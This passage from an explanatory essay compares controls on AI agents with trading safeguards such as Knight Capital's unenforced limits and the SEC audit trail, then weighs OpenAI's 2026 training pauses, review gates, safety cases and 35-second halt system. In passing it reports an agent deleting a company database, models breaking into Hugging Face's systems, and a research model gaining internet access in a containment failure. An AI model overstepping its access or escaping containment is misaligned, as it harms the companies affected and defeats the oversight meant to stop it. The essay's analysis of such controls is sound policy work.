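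4. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed a rescue by outside investors. The SEC also fined it $12 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a written limit of $2 million, but, as with PocketOS's access token, no software enforced the limit, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. A rule can require automatic limits, but someone still has to connect them, and inspectors may discover only after a loss that nobody did.

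Shared trading records took longer to set up. In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail that follows every order from when a customer places it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it eight years later, in 2020. Common records for agents that work across many companies could take at least as long, since those companies have no shared regulator to require them.

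The comparison with agents works best for payments. Software can check a payment's amount against a limit and its recipient against a list, much as the Market Access Rule requires for orders. Many other actions have no comparable number. The storage agent's command is the same whether a bucket holds old drafts or the only copy of the invoices, and a limit on deletion size would not distinguish between the two cases.

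Trading also passes through registered brokers and a small number of exchanges, where regulators can enforce limits, while agents act through many websites and company systems. Knight lost mostly its own money within an hour, so it had a strong reason to want working controls. But a company whose agent leaks a stranger's data may never notice the harm or pay for it.

### What OpenAI's pauses show

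Companies can also restrict their own work. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, despite having strong competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), on August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

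OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's rules. Training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

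OpenAI can also use a central system to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much shorter than the runs in the Claude intrusions, which lasted 10 hours or more. At the rate Knight lost money, it would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds, instead of $460 million in total. But the agent at PocketOS needed only about a quarter of that time to delete the database. The 35 seconds also start when the order is given, so they don't include the time people take to notice a problem.

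People can give more careful attention to reviews before wider use than to approvals of single actions, because each model needs only a few such reviews, and reviewers can take days and ask for more evidence. The value of these reviews depends on whether reviewers ever say no. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many models a review delayed or sent back.

The pauses are good evidence that a leading AI company can slow down without a law forcing its rivals to do the same, but weaker evidence that it would do so whenever the risk justified it. They were short and stopped training and testing, not the sale of existing products. The August pause came four weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the September pause followed a containment failure. A company that was behind might have decided differently, since players in the race experiment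 took more risks when they were losing. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI or a rival stopped a training run because a safety case had failed, before any model had escaped.
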